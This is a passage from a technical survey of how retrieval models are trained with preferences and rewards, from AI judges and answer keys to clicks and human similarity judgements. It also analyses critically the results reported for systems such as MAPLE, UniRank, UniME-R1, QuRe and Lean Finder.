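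On bias, Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, use reinforcement learning with a reward they designed. For each query, the system briefly trains the network that processes the query, runs the search, and then resets the network. The reward favours results that match the query according to a larger CLIP model. If a test flags the query as sensitive to bias, the system also subtracts a penalty proportional to

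$$d(x,y)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\alpha_c(y)\Big(p_c-\frac{1}{C}\Big)$$

where $\alpha_c(y)$ is the degree to which picture $y$ belongs to group $c$, and $p_c$ is that group's share of the candidates. If 80% of the candidates are men, a picture of a man gets a penalty of 0.3 and a picture of a woman gets a bonus of 0.3, before scaling. The target of equal shares is built into the formula.

This lowered a measure of gender skew in the top 1,000 results from 0.478 to 0.053 on FACET, a dataset the researchers hadn't used to define the groups. Age skew barely changed, from 0.744 to 0.742. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 68.3% to 70.4%, probably because the larger CLIP model acts as a teacher. The test for sensitive queries lets the system leave other searches unchanged, which a single setting of $t$ for every query cannot do, but the extra training delays each search.

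## Can another model or an answer key replace the human judge?

Human judgements are too slow and expensive for most retrieval training, so researchers usually use either another model, which can judge whether an image fits a query, or the dataset's answer key, which records the right result for each query. Both can replace people fairly well for judging relevance, although reinforcement learning often adds only about a point over supervised training. So far, researchers have not used either one to measure whether people like the results.

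The HPIR test of attractive search results took about 9,000 answers from people to cover 150 queries, while *Learning from Failures* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 643,080 training examples with model-written annotations. Relevance is also easier than taste to judge without people, because a program can check results against a known match, such as the photograph that came with a caption or the passage that answers a question about a document. There is no such answer key for which of two sofas looks nicer.

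### A yes-or-no judge for lookalikes

Contrastive training mostly compares the right picture with unrelated ones, so a model can do well without learning small differences. Zhao and colleagues at Apple built MAPLE to teach these differences to a generative vision-language model that they had converted into an embedding model. They found that generative vision-language models are good at telling whether an image and a text match, but lose some of this ability when converted. MAPLE therefore uses the original model as a judge to train the converted one.

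The training pictures come from Open Images, a public collection of photographs. The researchers use DINOv2, a network that compares images without using text, to remove near-duplicates and then find the pictures most similar to each one that remains. A generative vision-language model processes each set of similar pictures together and generates captions that distinguish them.

During training, the frozen judge scores each candidate by its confidence that the image and the text match. For the text "a red sofa under a window", the judge might give 0.94 to the original picture, 0.30 to a red sofa beside a lamp and 0.12 to a red armchair under a window. These scores set the order of the candidates, so a lookalike that scores higher than the original picture becomes the preferred result.

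The main test of fine distinctions is Winoground, which has 400 sets of two images and two captions. The two captions in a set use the same words in a different order, as in "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog". A model earns the text score for a set only if it picks the right caption for both images, and the image score only if it picks the right image for both captions. Random guessing scores 25% on each.

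| Model | Text score (%) | Image score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 39.8 | 17.0 |
| MAPLE, 2 billion parameters | 43.0 | 22.5 |
| 7 billion parameters, contrastive loss only | 42.5 | 20.5 |
| The same with added hard negatives | 49.3 | 24.8 |
| MAPLE, 7 billion parameters | 56.0 | 32.7 |

MAPLE leads SigLIP 2, a strong dual encoder with about two billion parameters, by 16 points on both scores. But the version of MAPLE closest to SigLIP 2 in size leads by only three points on text and five or six on images. The fairest comparison is with the same seven-billion-parameter model after contrastive training with hard negatives. The judge's preferences add 6.7 points on text and 7.9 on images to that result, which is less than half of the lead over SigLIP 2 on text and about half on images.

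The image scores are low for every model. SigLIP 2 does worse than guessing, which can happen when a model scores the same image higher for both captions. Even the best version of MAPLE fails on two-thirds of the sets. On ordinary caption search, it puts the right MSCOCO photograph first for 60.3% of captions, compared with 56.1% for SigLIP 2.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the gap between a model's scores for matching and mismatched pairs. On MMVP, another test of visual detail, the preference loss nearly tripled the average gap, from 0.0033 to 0.0094. This fits the idea that the model learns some of the judge's ability to tell lookalikes apart. The model can also learn the judge's mistakes, and the researchers acknowledge that the embeddings may inherit the judge's biases. Nobody checked a sample of the judge's verdicts against human ones.

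### RLHF without human comparisons

A reranker from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Alibaba follows the steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) much more closely. *UniRank* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the reranker's training as RLHF, but the preferences come from labels that mark each candidate as relevant or not, rather than from people comparing results.

UniRank reorders lists that mix text and images. In one task, the query is a question about a scientific paper and the candidates are its paragraphs, figures and tables. In the other, the query is a product and the candidates are design patents that it might infringe. The training has four steps:

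1. Supervised training teaches Qwen3-VL, a generative vision-language model, to read a query and a candidate and answer "yes" or "no". For patents, the answers are "high-risk" and "low-risk". The relevance score is the model's confidence in the first of the two answers, as with the judge in MAPLE.
2. The trained model then scores candidates for labelled queries that the researchers had held back. Irrelevant candidates that land near the top become hard negatives.
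3. A reward model learns from pairs of answers. For an irrelevant candidate, "no" is the preferred answer and "yes" the rejected one, and for a relevant candidate it is the reverse. The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
4. GRPO trains the reranker to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Unlike the preference pairs in earlier sections, each pair here contains two answers about one candidate, and a label marks which answer is correct. GRPO trains on the same held-back candidates as the reward model, so the labels are already available. A program could look up each label and reward the correct answer without a reward model. The researchers don't test this simpler version.

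UniRank changes how GRPO forms its groups. It groups up to 30 candidates for the same query, samples one answer for each, and compares the rewards across candidates. GRPO normally samples several answers to the same question, but with only two possible answers, the samples would often be identical and every advantage would be zero.

The ablation removes one part of the training at a time. In the table, recall@k is the percentage of queries with at least one relevant candidate among the first $k$.

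| Training | Papers @1 | Papers @3 | Papers @5 | Patents @1 | Patents @3 | Patents @5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervised step | 44.4 | 77.8 | 81.1 | 49.7 | 77.3 | 89.3 |
| Supervised step only | 46.7 | 82.2 | 84.4 | 63.0 | 84.9 | 91.5 |
| Random negatives | 51.1 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 63.6 | 83.5 | 93.4 |
| Full training | 60.0 | 84.4 | 95.6 | 65.2 | 83.5 | 93.4 |

On papers, the preference steps appear to raise recall@1 by 13 points, from 46.7% to 60.0%, but this gain probably rests on very few queries. The paper lists 386 test queries, yet no whole number of correct results out of 386 rounds to either percentage. Nearly all the recall figures for this task fit a test of 45 queries. If the test was that size, correct first results rose from 21 to 27, and a difference of six queries could easily be luck.

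The patent test is about ten times larger, and there the gain shrinks to 2.2 points. Recall@3 even falls slightly, from 84.9% to 83.5%.

The full version in this comparison also trains on more data, because the preference steps use queries held back from the supervised model. For papers, that means 25% more labelled queries. The ablation doesn't include continued supervised training on the same hard negatives, which would show whether reinforcement learning contributes anything beyond the extra examples. The preference steps add about 70% to the training time, or 22 hours on top of 30 for patents.

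Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, labelled both the training set and the test set for patents. A high score therefore means agreement with Gemini's labels about which designs look alike, which may not match the judgment of a court or a customer. Part of UniRank's 7.3-point lead over the best rival on patents may come from being the only model in the comparison trained on Gemini's labels.

For papers, the labels come from MMDocIR, an existing benchmark for searching long documents.

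### Rewarding a higher rank for the right answer

Several retrieval systems from 2026 use GRPO without a reward model. Their training data include the correct result for each query, so a program can compute the reward from that result's rank.

GRPO needs several different outputs for the same input, but an embedding model normally produces the same embedding every time. Flow-matching image generators had a similar problem, which researchers solved by adding noise. For retrieval, the usual solution is to have the model write text before it computes the embedding. Different texts lead to different embeddings, and training favours the texts that rank the target higher.

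Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ELVA*, have the model summarise each query and each candidate and end with a special token, whose internal representation becomes the embedding. The model produces eight versions, and each earns two rewards. With $s_+$ for the target's similarity to the query and $s_k$ for that of the wrong candidate at rank $k$, the margin reward is

$$R_{\text{margin}}=\max\big(0,\;s_+-\max_k s_k-\delta\big)$$

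This is zero until the target leads the strongest wrong candidate by at least $\delta$. The ranking reward also covers the cases where the target is behind. If the target is at rank $r$,

$$R_{\text{rank}}=\frac{s_+}{1+\log r}-\gamma\sum_{k\neq r}s_k(\log k-1)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the wrong candidates. Liu and colleagues designed the sum to put similar wrong candidates above dissimilar ones. If the query is "a standing dog", for example, a lying dog should rank above a car. But the answer key identifies only the target, and the ranks of all other candidates come from the model's own similarities. The reward has no outside information about whether a lying dog or a standing cat is the better near miss. As printed, the formula also gives a bonus for a wrong candidate in first place, because $\log 1-1$ is negative.

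### An adviser that reads the failed results

The reward in *Learning from Failures* is easier to interpret. Its system, UniME-R1, first searches with an ordinary embedding. A separate model, the adviser, then reads the query and the top five results. If the adviser judges that the target is among them, it reorders the five results. Otherwise, it writes a short description of what the search got wrong and what to look for, and the system searches the whole collection again with this text added to the query.

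Suppose the query is a photo of a red sofa with the request "the same, but with wooden legs", and the first search returns red sofas with metal legs. A useful description would put the emphasis on the legs. To score it, Sun and colleagues embed the query with the description attached, using an embedding model that stays frozen, and compute

$$R_{\text{cot}}=\frac{1}{\text{rank}(c^+)}\cdot\big(s(c^+)-\bar s(\mathcal{N})\big)$$

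Here $c^+$ is the target, $s(c^+)$ is its similarity to the new query, and $\bar s(\mathcal{N})$ is the average similarity of a set $\mathcal{N}$ of wrong candidates. The set contains hard negatives and the other items in the batch.

If a description gives the target a score of 0.60 and the wrong candidates an average of 0.35, the margin is 0.25. If one of those candidates, a metal-legged sofa, scores 0.63, the target ranks second and the reward is half the margin, or 0.125. Another description might raise the target to 0.66 and lower the metal-legged sofa to 0.61, while the wrong candidates average 0.36. The target then ranks first, and the reward is the full margin of 0.30. GRPO makes the second description more likely and the first less likely.

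When the target scores below the average wrong candidate, the margin is negative, so a better rank lowers the reward when the two parts are multiplied. This should be rare, because many of the wrong candidates are unrelated to the query.

Three other rewards train the adviser to use the required format, to judge correctly whether the target is among the top five, and to order the five results in line with relevance scores from a vision-language model. UniME-R1 therefore also relies on AI feedback. The vision-language model also helps to choose the hard negatives by removing any candidate that fits the query at least as well as the labelled target. This should keep some good but unlabelled results from counting as wrong.

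Most of the improvement came from supervised training. On MMEB-V2, a collection of 78 retrieval tasks with images, videos and documents, the initial search scored 63.5. Supervised training, which taught the adviser to imitate a larger model's annotations, raised this to 68.8, and GRPO raised it to 69.9. Leaving out the reward for the description lowered the score by only 0.3.

These figures are for an embedding model with two billion parameters. The paper also gives results for a four-billion-parameter version, but its category scores were probably copied by mistake. All twelve are identical to those of MMEmb-R1, another group's system, and they don't average to the image and video totals printed beside them.

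GRPO also changed how often the adviser chose to search again rather than reorder the results. For image queries, the share sent to reordering differed from the share whose target was in the top five by 17.3 points before GRPO and 5.3 points after. For documents, the difference grew from 2.4 to 5.7 points. These overall shares don't show whether the adviser chose correctly for individual queries. A perfect choice between the two routes would have brought the overall score to 72.2, so improving this decision could still add more to the score than GRPO did.

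### When is writing worth the time?

Writing out reasoning before every search is slow and can worsen results for simple queries. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use GRPO in *MMEmb-R1* to teach a model when to write out its reasoning and when to compute the embedding directly. For each query, they measure how much reasoning raises the similarity to the known target. They reward reasoning when the gain is large, minus a penalty for long texts. Another reward depends on the target's rank.

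The model scored 65.0 on MMEB-V2 when it chose whether to reason about each query, 63.6 when it always reasoned and 60.4 when it never did. Choosing at random gave 60.6, so the model had learned something about which queries benefit from reasoning. When it made the choice itself, it processed 10.0 queries per second, compared with 5.8 for the version that always reasons.

Using AI feedback to select the reasoning examples for training improved the result at least as much as the reinforcement learning that taught the model when to reason. Before GRPO, the system measures a 32-billion-parameter judge's confidence that a query matches its target, with and without each piece of reasoning, and keeps the pieces that raise it. Skipping this selection lowered the final score by 2.2 points, to 62.8, while always reasoning lowered it by 1.4.

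Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reason What Matters*, also check whether reasoning helps. In their system, ReWAM, a reasoning text gets a reward of 1 if it widens the gap between the target and the wrong candidates by more than 0.01 compared with no reasoning, −1 if it narrows the gap by more than that, and 0 otherwise. A text therefore gets no credit for a gap that existed without it, though it can still get the reward on an easy query by widening the gap further.

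The table shows what each system gained, with the closest comparison that its developers report.

| System | Test | Comparison | Score | Trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniME-R1 | MMEB-V2 | Supervised adviser | 68.8 | 69.9 |
| MMEmb-R1 | MMEB-V2 | Always reasons | 63.6 | 65.0 |
| ReWAM | MMEB-V2 | No reinforcement learning | 65.7 | 66.5 |
| ELVA | M-BEIR | LamRA-Ret, an earlier model | 56.6 | 58.7 |

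The gains range from 0.8 to 2.1 points, and the largest, ELVA's gain over LamRA-Ret, comes from the least controlled comparison. The two models differ in both reinforcement learning and summary writing, and the researchers don't report a version of ELVA that writes summaries without the reinforcement learning. ELVA's lead also shrinks to 0.3 points (64.0 versus 63.7) when both models use the same reranker.

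Ordinary GRPO accounts for only 0.3 of ReWAM's 0.8 points. The rest comes from using a very large model that sees the target and three hard negatives. This model checks whether the input supports each claim in the reasoning and whether the claim helps distinguish the target. Training then gives more credit to the words that become more likely given the results of these checks. Jiang and colleagues added this step because ordinary GRPO rewards a whole text at once, including any false or irrelevant claims.

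They blame the same weakness for poor results on unfamiliar tasks. In their experiments, GRPO improved retrieval on tasks like those in training, but only marginally on others. ELVA's results look more encouraging. When Liu and colleagues left three kinds of task out of the training, ELVA averaged 48.3 on them, against 45.6 for LamRA-Ret. That lead is slightly larger than on familiar tasks, but the summaries may again explain part of it. Isolating the effect of the reward requires comparing the same system before and after GRPO, as in ReWAM.

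Training takes fairly little compute. UniME-R1 used 13,150 examples for GRPO and ELVA about 11,000, which took 16 hours on eight GPUs. Processing the database takes more if the model must write a text for every picture in it. In tests by Sun and colleagues, an earlier system that does this needed 0.27 seconds per candidate, while UniME-R1 needed 0.01 because it writes only for queries. At those rates, a collection of 75 million pictures would take about 234 days to process with the earlier system and nine with UniME-R1. A company would divide the work among many machines, but it would still pay 27 times as much for computing with the earlier system.

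### Training the captions instead

Another approach is to improve the text given to the retrieval model without changing the model itself. Video search systems often store an automatic caption with each video to help match it to queries. In *Captioning for Text-Video Retrieval via Dual-Group Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2025) found that these captions tend to be too generic. Videos of two different cats might both get a caption about a cat walking around a room, which doesn't help to tell them apart.

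The usual measures of caption quality don't correct this. They score captions higher for overlapping with a reference text, and the top-scoring caption often wasn't the best one for retrieval. The correlation between the two choices was only 0.30.

The researchers therefore let a retrieval model choose the better caption. A captioning model writes several captions for each video, and the retrieval model scores each one against the video's query without seeing the video. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "True" to the probability of "False". The preferences thus combine an answer key, which links the query to the video, with a model's judgement of the caption.

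Ordinary DPO would compare captions of the same video. The dual-group version also compares captions of different videos. As before, $d_\theta$ is the change in log-probability since preference training began. For a preferred caption $c_w$ of video $v_i$ and a rejected caption $c_l$ of video $v_j$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DG}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda_{ij}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[d_\theta(c_w\mid v_i)-d_\theta(c_l\mid v_j)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

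The weight $\lambda_{ij}$ balances pairs from the same video against pairs from different videos. The cross-video pairs need almost no extra computation, because training already calculates both log-probabilities for the pairs within each video.

However, the unknown term $\beta\log Z(v)$ cancels in DPO only when both outputs have the same input. When the captions belong to different videos, the difference $\beta\log Z(v_i)-\beta\log Z(v_j)$ remains, and the loss omits it, so the cross-video comparison is a heuristic. It can also lower the probability of the best available caption for a hard-to-describe video merely because another video's caption scored higher.

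Better captions help only if the retrieval model uses them. Lee and colleagues found that a standard model's results hardly changed when they replaced the captions with random ones. They fixed this by giving each word a learned marker that shows whether it belongs to the caption or the query. With better captions and these markers, they report better retrieval on several video benchmarks.

The same idea could work for image search, since a company can write and store a caption for each picture before anyone searches. It would work better for details a query might mention, such as wooden legs, than for qualities that depend on the viewer.

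### What a relevance judge leaves out

All these systems optimise relevance. If a search for "sofa" finds ten pictures of sofas, a relevance judge has little basis for ranking the well-lit one higher. Training on an answer key can even lower the score of a better photograph that isn't the labelled target. The filter in UniME-R1 can prevent this by removing the photograph from the hard negatives, but it doesn't reward the photograph for being better.

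These rewards also don't measure harm or bias. Results that show only male doctors can still get the maximum reward, and so can a disturbing picture if it is the labelled target. None of the systems learns from what people do after a search, such as whether they click a result or reword their query.

A model judge is limited partly by the question researchers ask it. They could ask the judge in MAPLE which picture looks better or which might upset someone, much as aesthetic models have supplied preferences for search. They would then need evidence that its answers agree with people's, which is harder to get than a check against known captions. An answer key cannot make these judgments because it records only which result belongs to which query.

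## Where do people's own judgements of search results enter?

People judge a search engine's results when they click on some and ignore others. Researchers have used such judgements to improve search since long before RLHF. In recent work on image retrieval, though, they mainly use people's judgements to test models and rarely to train them. The clearest example of a search engine trained with DPO on its own users' feedback is one for mathematical theorems, not images.

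### Marking results as good or bad

The most direct way to use a person's judgement is to ask for it during the search. In relevance feedback, the person marks some of the first results as good or bad, and the system searches again with an adjusted query. Rocchio's version for text documents, the starting point of this field, treats the query and the documents as lists of numbers. With $G$ for the results marked good and $B$ for those marked bad, the new query is

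$$q'=q+\frac{b}{|G|}\sum_{u\in G}u-\frac{c}{|B|}\sum_{u\in B}u$$

where $b$ and $c$ set how far the query moves. If someone marks bright sofas as good and dim ones as bad, the query moves towards the bright ones. DPO with a frozen image network also moves a query's embedding from the rejected picture towards the preferred one. But relevance feedback changes only one person's current query, while DPO changes the model for everyone.

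Rui, Huang and colleagues brought the method to image search in *Relevance Feedback* (1998). They thought existing image search systems were of limited use. By 2003 there was enough work on the method for Zhou and Huang to write a long review, *Relevance feedback in image retrieval*. The idea has recently spread to image generation. In *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a user marks generated images as liked or disliked. The system counts how often each feature, such as a realistic style, occurs in each group, and rewrites the prompt to match the user's preferences. The researchers tested it with 15 people.

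Relevance feedback needs people who are willing to mark results, and most aren't. Search engines therefore turned to something people do anyway.

### What a click reveals

In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, Joachims (2002) trained a search engine on clicks but warned against treating a click as proof that a result is relevant. People usually look at only the first ten or so links and click on the most promising of those, even if a much better page is further down. In an earlier experiment, three ranking methods differed clearly in quality, yet the average position of the clicked links was between 6.0 and 6.3 for all three.

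Clicks on search results can provide preference pairs without asking people any questions. Suppose a person clicks on results 1, 3 and 7. If they read from top to bottom, they must have seen result 2 and passed it over before clicking on result 3. Joachims therefore counts result 3 as preferred to result 2, and result 7 as preferred to results 2, 4, 5 and 6.

He trained a ranking function on them with a method called Ranking SVM. The score of a page $y$ for a query $x$ is a weighted sum of features, $s_\theta(x,y)=\theta\cdot\Phi(x,y)$. The features include the page's rank in five existing search engines and the overlap between its title and the query. Training minimises

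$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2+C\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\max\big(0,\;1-[s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)$$

The left-hand term keeps the weights small, and $C$ sets the balance between the two terms. As in the pairwise logistic loss, only the difference between the two scores matters, but here a pair stops contributing to the loss once the preferred page's score is higher by at least 1.

Every pair from this rule places a lower-ranked result above a higher-ranked one, so a system could satisfy all of them by reversing the ranking. Joachims also required each clicked page to score higher than 50 random candidates, to stabilise training and keep the new ranking fairly close to the original. The reference model in DPO serves roughly the same purpose.

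About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used the search engine for three weeks, producing 260 queries with at least one click. To test the trained version, Joachims merged its results with Google's into one list that showed almost the same number of links from each, without revealing which was which. People clicked on more of the trained version's links for 29 queries and on more of Google's for 13. The other 46 queries were ties or had no clicks. The trained version's lead is unlikely to be luck, but it holds only for this small group with similar interests.

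Clicks on pictures are harder to interpret than clicks on web links. Image search engines usually show results in a grid, so it is less safe to assume that people read from top to bottom. A thumbnail already shows the picture, so a satisfied person may never click. A strange or shocking thumbnail can attract clicks from people who were looking for something else. As with web pages, people can't click on a picture that the search engine didn't show.

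### Why Pinterest also pays for labels

Pinterest, a service for finding and saving pictures, tracks what people click on and save. Wang, Whitworth and colleagues at the company explain in *Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search* (2026) that position, presentation and attention affect clicks, whatever the quality of the content. A change that personalises results can increase clicks while filling the top positions with pictures that don't match the query. Pinterest therefore also measures relevance whenever it tests a new ranking on live traffic.

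Paid annotators used to provide the ratings, on a scale from 1 (highly irrelevant) to 5 (highly relevant). The company has since fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on about 800,000 of these human ratings, and the model now rates the results. For each query, the relevance levels $l_k$ of the first 25 results are combined into one score that gives more weight to the top positions:

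$$\text{sDCG@25}=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{25}l_k/\log_2(1+k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{25}5/\log_2(1+k)}$$

A page of 25 highly relevant results scores 1, and a page of 25 highly irrelevant ones scores 0.2.

The model gave the same rating as the annotator 82.9% of the time and was within one level 94.2% of the time, which Wang and colleagues describe as comparable to the agreement between annotators. But it scored only 0.507 on a measure that corrects for chance agreement and gives more weight to large errors, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. One likely reason for the lower score is that most results get the same rating, so a model can often match the annotator by repeating that rating. An older model that read a caption instead of seeing the picture still matched the annotators 80.8% of the time, but its chance-corrected score was only 0.429.

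The model's score for a query is also slightly too high, on average 0.021 above the human score. This matters little when comparing two rankings, because the same model rates both and the bias cancels. The average error in the difference between two rankings was zero to three decimal places. The errors for individual queries vary more, especially outside the United States. Four-fifths of them lay between −0.013 and 0.013 in the US, but between −0.065 and 0.070 in Brazil. The training labels were mostly for English queries.

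The main benefit is that a rating now costs 0.002 cents instead of about ten cents. A batch also takes two hours instead of two days. The lower cost let Pinterest sample more queries and balance them by topic and popularity. It can now detect changes in relevance of 0.25% or less, whereas before it could only detect changes of at least 1.3%.

People's judgements enter this system through the 800,000 training labels, for which annotators rated how well a picture matches someone else's query. The labels don't record whether the person who typed the query liked the result. Clicks still play a part, because the model's text input for each picture includes past queries for which many users engaged with it. Wang and colleagues use the ratings to evaluate rankings and don't report training the search engine on them.

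### Choosing between two sets of shirts

In *QuRe*, a study of composed image retrieval, Kwak, Inhar and colleagues (2025) asked people which fashion search results they preferred. In this kind of search, someone might upload a photo of a shirt and add "blue, with short sleeves". The results should have those features and otherwise resemble the photo.

The usual datasets for this task mark only one picture per query as correct, so if the query describes a blue shirt with short sleeves, contrastive training also lowers the scores of other shirts that fit. QuRe instead compares the target with one picture treated as wrong at a time, using the Bradley-Terry loss from reward modelling without a reference model. This works only if that picture does not also fit the query.

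To find such pictures, the system ranks the whole collection by the current model's scores and finds the two largest drops between neighbouring scores below the target. Suppose the target scores 0.80 and the next pictures score 0.79, 0.78, 0.70, 0.69, 0.67, 0.55 and 0.54. The largest drops are from 0.78 to 0.70 and from 0.67 to 0.55. The system leaves out the pictures at 0.79 and 0.78 because they score so close to the target that they may also be right, and those at 0.55 and below because they are too easy. The three in between are the hard negatives, and the system picks one at random in each pass through the training data.

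During the first sixth of training, when the scores aren't yet reliable, any picture except the target can be used as the wrong picture. After that, the system searches for hard negatives at regular intervals. In Kwak and colleagues' comparison, choosing negatives this way gave better recall than drawing them from the whole collection or from the 100 highest-scoring pictures. The training preferences come entirely from the dataset's labels and the model's own scores.

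People's judgements are used only in testing. For a dataset called HP-FashionIQ, 61 participants each answered 50 questions, giving 3,050 queries. Each question showed a query and two sets of five results, presented as coming from two online shops but produced by two of four existing models, picked at random. The participant rated both sets and chose one. The researchers removed 307 queries because a participant had marked the results as unrelated to the picture or the text, and another 28 because the choice contradicted the participant's own ratings, which left 2,715. Only one person judged each query, whereas HPIR, the test of attractive search results, has 30 labels per comparison.

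To test a model, the researchers average its scores for the five pictures in each set. Among the queries where Set 1 gets the higher average, they count how often the participant also chose Set 1. The table compares this figure with the model's recall on FashionIQ, the dataset that supplied the queries. Recall is averaged over the first 10 and the first 50 results.

| Model | Recall (%) | Agreement with people (%) |
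|---|---|---|
| CosMo | 35.5 | 73.0 |
| MGUR | 35.5 | 74.0 |
| Bi-BLIP4CIR | 52.6 | 67.3 |
| CLIP4CIR | 55.0 | 74.5 |
| CoVR-BLIP | 60.2 | 73.2 |
| SPRC | 62.1 | 73.8 |
| QuRe | 63.0 | 74.6 |

Kwak and colleagues conclude that QuRe agrees best with people's judgements, but its lead over CLIP4CIR is 0.1 points, or at most three queries. A version of QuRe built on an older model agreed slightly more often, at 75.3%, although its recall was six points lower.

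The measure itself also has a problem, because the table includes the four models whose results the participants saw: CLIP4CIR, Bi-BLIP4CIR, CoVR-BLIP and SPRC. A model's top five pictures have the highest average score it can give to any five, so it always scores its own set above the other one. When its own set is shown, its agreement with people is therefore the share of participants who preferred that set. Each query has one winner and one loser, so this share should average 50% across the four models if the order of the sets makes no difference. To reach their overall average of 72%, the four would need to agree with people on about 94% of the remaining queries. QuRe, whose results the participants did not see, agreed with people only 74.6% of the time.

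A more likely explanation is that participants chose Set 1 more often than Set 2. If they chose it 72% of the time, a model that scored the sets at random would also get 72%. That would explain why such different models get similar figures. The researchers don't report how often people chose each set. The 2,715 choices are still useful, but a fairer test would count agreement on both sets and leave out queries that show the tested model's own results.

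On CIRCO, a test with several correct pictures per query, QuRe scored 23.2 for its first five results, compared with 18.4 for CoVR-BLIP. A newer version of CoVR-BLIP, built on the same underlying model as QuRe, also scored 23.2. The first comparison seems to support the claim that QuRe finds more of the relevant pictures, but the second does not.

### A search engine that learns from its users' votes

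Lean Finder, a search engine for Lean theorems, trains on its users' judgements. It searches text, so its results are not direct evidence about image search. But it is effectively a dual encoder, with one network that embeds both queries and theorems, and the same training would work on image embeddings.

Lu and colleagues first trained it with a contrastive loss and put it online. They then collected its 1,154 preference examples from three sources:

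- Users vote individual results up or down. Each result with an upvote forms a pair with each downvoted result for the same query.
- Users compare the results of Lean Finder and an older engine, Lean Search, without knowing which is which. GPT-4o then decides which of the theorems were helpful or unhelpful, in line with the user's choice.
- For questions from a Lean discussion forum, GPT-4o judges Lean Finder's results without any human verdict.

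The examples therefore range from purely human judgements to pure AI feedback, and the researchers give no breakdown by source. They checked GPT-4o against users. In 63 comparisons where the user preferred one engine, GPT-4o chose the same one 58 times. In 37 others, where the user had called a tie or rejected both, it gave the same answer only 15 times, and most of the mismatches came from it picking a winner. In a separate check of 35 queries with votes on individual theorems, it matched every vote on 31. GPT-4o is thus a reasonable substitute for users when one result is clearly better, but using it on undecided cases would add preferences that users didn't have. Lean Finder's training leaves out comparisons where the user rejected both engines.

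To measure the effect of preference training, five people with experience of Lean ranked the results of several systems for 128 real questions, with the systems' names hidden and ties allowed. Lean Finder got 139 first places with the training and 132 without it. It was among the top three on 81.6% of the valid ballots with the training and 76.7% without it. These percentages imply 283 valid ballots, so the training added 14 places in the top three. Recall@1 was lower with the training on all five kinds of test query.

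This is a small gain from five judges. An earlier step, training on questions that GPT-4o wrote in the style of real users, raised the number of first places from 90 to 132. The later gain can't all be credited to DPO, because the same training stage also used the contrastive loss on new user queries. A version trained with those queries but without the preference pairs would show what the votes contributed.

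### Which picture looks more like this one?

People can also judge how similar two pictures are, which is what a search engine needs when the query is a picture. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, trained image networks on such judgements from NIGHTS, a set of 20,000 groups of three generated images. For each group, people chose which of two variations looked more like a reference image. The variations usually show the same kind of thing but differ in pose, layout, colour or number of objects. NIGHTS keeps only groups for which six to ten people all chose the same variation.

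Unlike the human comparisons used to train image reward models, the question isn't which picture is better. The form is the same, though, with the reference image $x$ as the query and the chosen variation $y_w$ preferred to the other one, $y_l$. With $s_\theta$ for the cosine similarity, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(0,\;0.05-[s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)$$

This is the Ranking SVM loss with a smaller margin. Once the chosen image leads by 0.05, the group has no further effect on training. The researchers use no reference model, but they train only LoRA matrices, which limits how much the network can change.

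They tested the networks on DeepFashion2, where the query is a customer's photo of a piece of clothing and the task is to find the same item among 21,438 shop pictures. The table shows the percentage of the 10,990 queries for which the top-ranked picture was correct.

| Image network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 8.02 | 11.69 |
| DINOv2 | 5.95 | 9.03 |
| CLIP | 4.59 | 8.62 |
| OpenCLIP | 14.88 | 16.85 |
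| SynCLR | 4.88 | 8.35 |
| DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP combined | 13.54 | 23.39 |

Every network improved, and CLIP nearly doubled its score. With over 10,000 queries, gains this large can't be luck. The networks also got better at finding pictures with the same number of objects, perhaps because the images in many NIGHTS groups differ in how many objects they show.

The models often got worse at recognising categories. OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on public data, lost 1.3 to 6.7 points of accuracy on each of the seven sets of everyday images in a standard benchmark. CLIP lost accuracy on five of the sets and gained on two. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that judgements of appearance can reduce accuracy when similar-looking things belong to different categories. For example, two birds of different species in the same pose may look more alike to most people than two birds of the same species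 in different poses.

The kind of judgement made a large difference. The researchers repeated the training with the same number of examples from three other sources. Training on people's judgements of small distortions, such as blur, hardly changed the clothing search results, and neither did training on groups built from ImageNet's category labels, without any human judgement of similarity. Training on judgements about concepts, such as which of an airplane, an elephant and a football is the odd one out, made the results worse. Even with NIGHTS, the results peaked after about 1,000 steps, a little more than one pass through the data, then declined but stayed above the starting point.

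Other researchers have tried to keep the benefits without the damage. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes an earlier method, gLocal, that changes the overall arrangement of the embeddings to match human judgements but preserves which images are close neighbours. gLocal maintained or slightly improved performance on other tasks. *Beginning with You* (2025) trains CLIP's image network on NIGHTS before training it on captions, reversing the usual order. AligNet, from *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), concentrates on similarity of meaning. It had very little effect on judgements of small distortions, and the effect was slightly positive for most models.

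All these methods give two pictures a single similarity score, but someone who uploads a photo of a red sofa may want the same colour or the same shape. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) introduces a measure that takes a text prompt as well as the images. In its odd-one-out tests, the general-purpose models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right 57.6% and 62.0% of the time, compared with 50.5% for DreamSim, a similarity measure trained on NIGHTS.

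## How much ordinary search accuracy does preference training cost?

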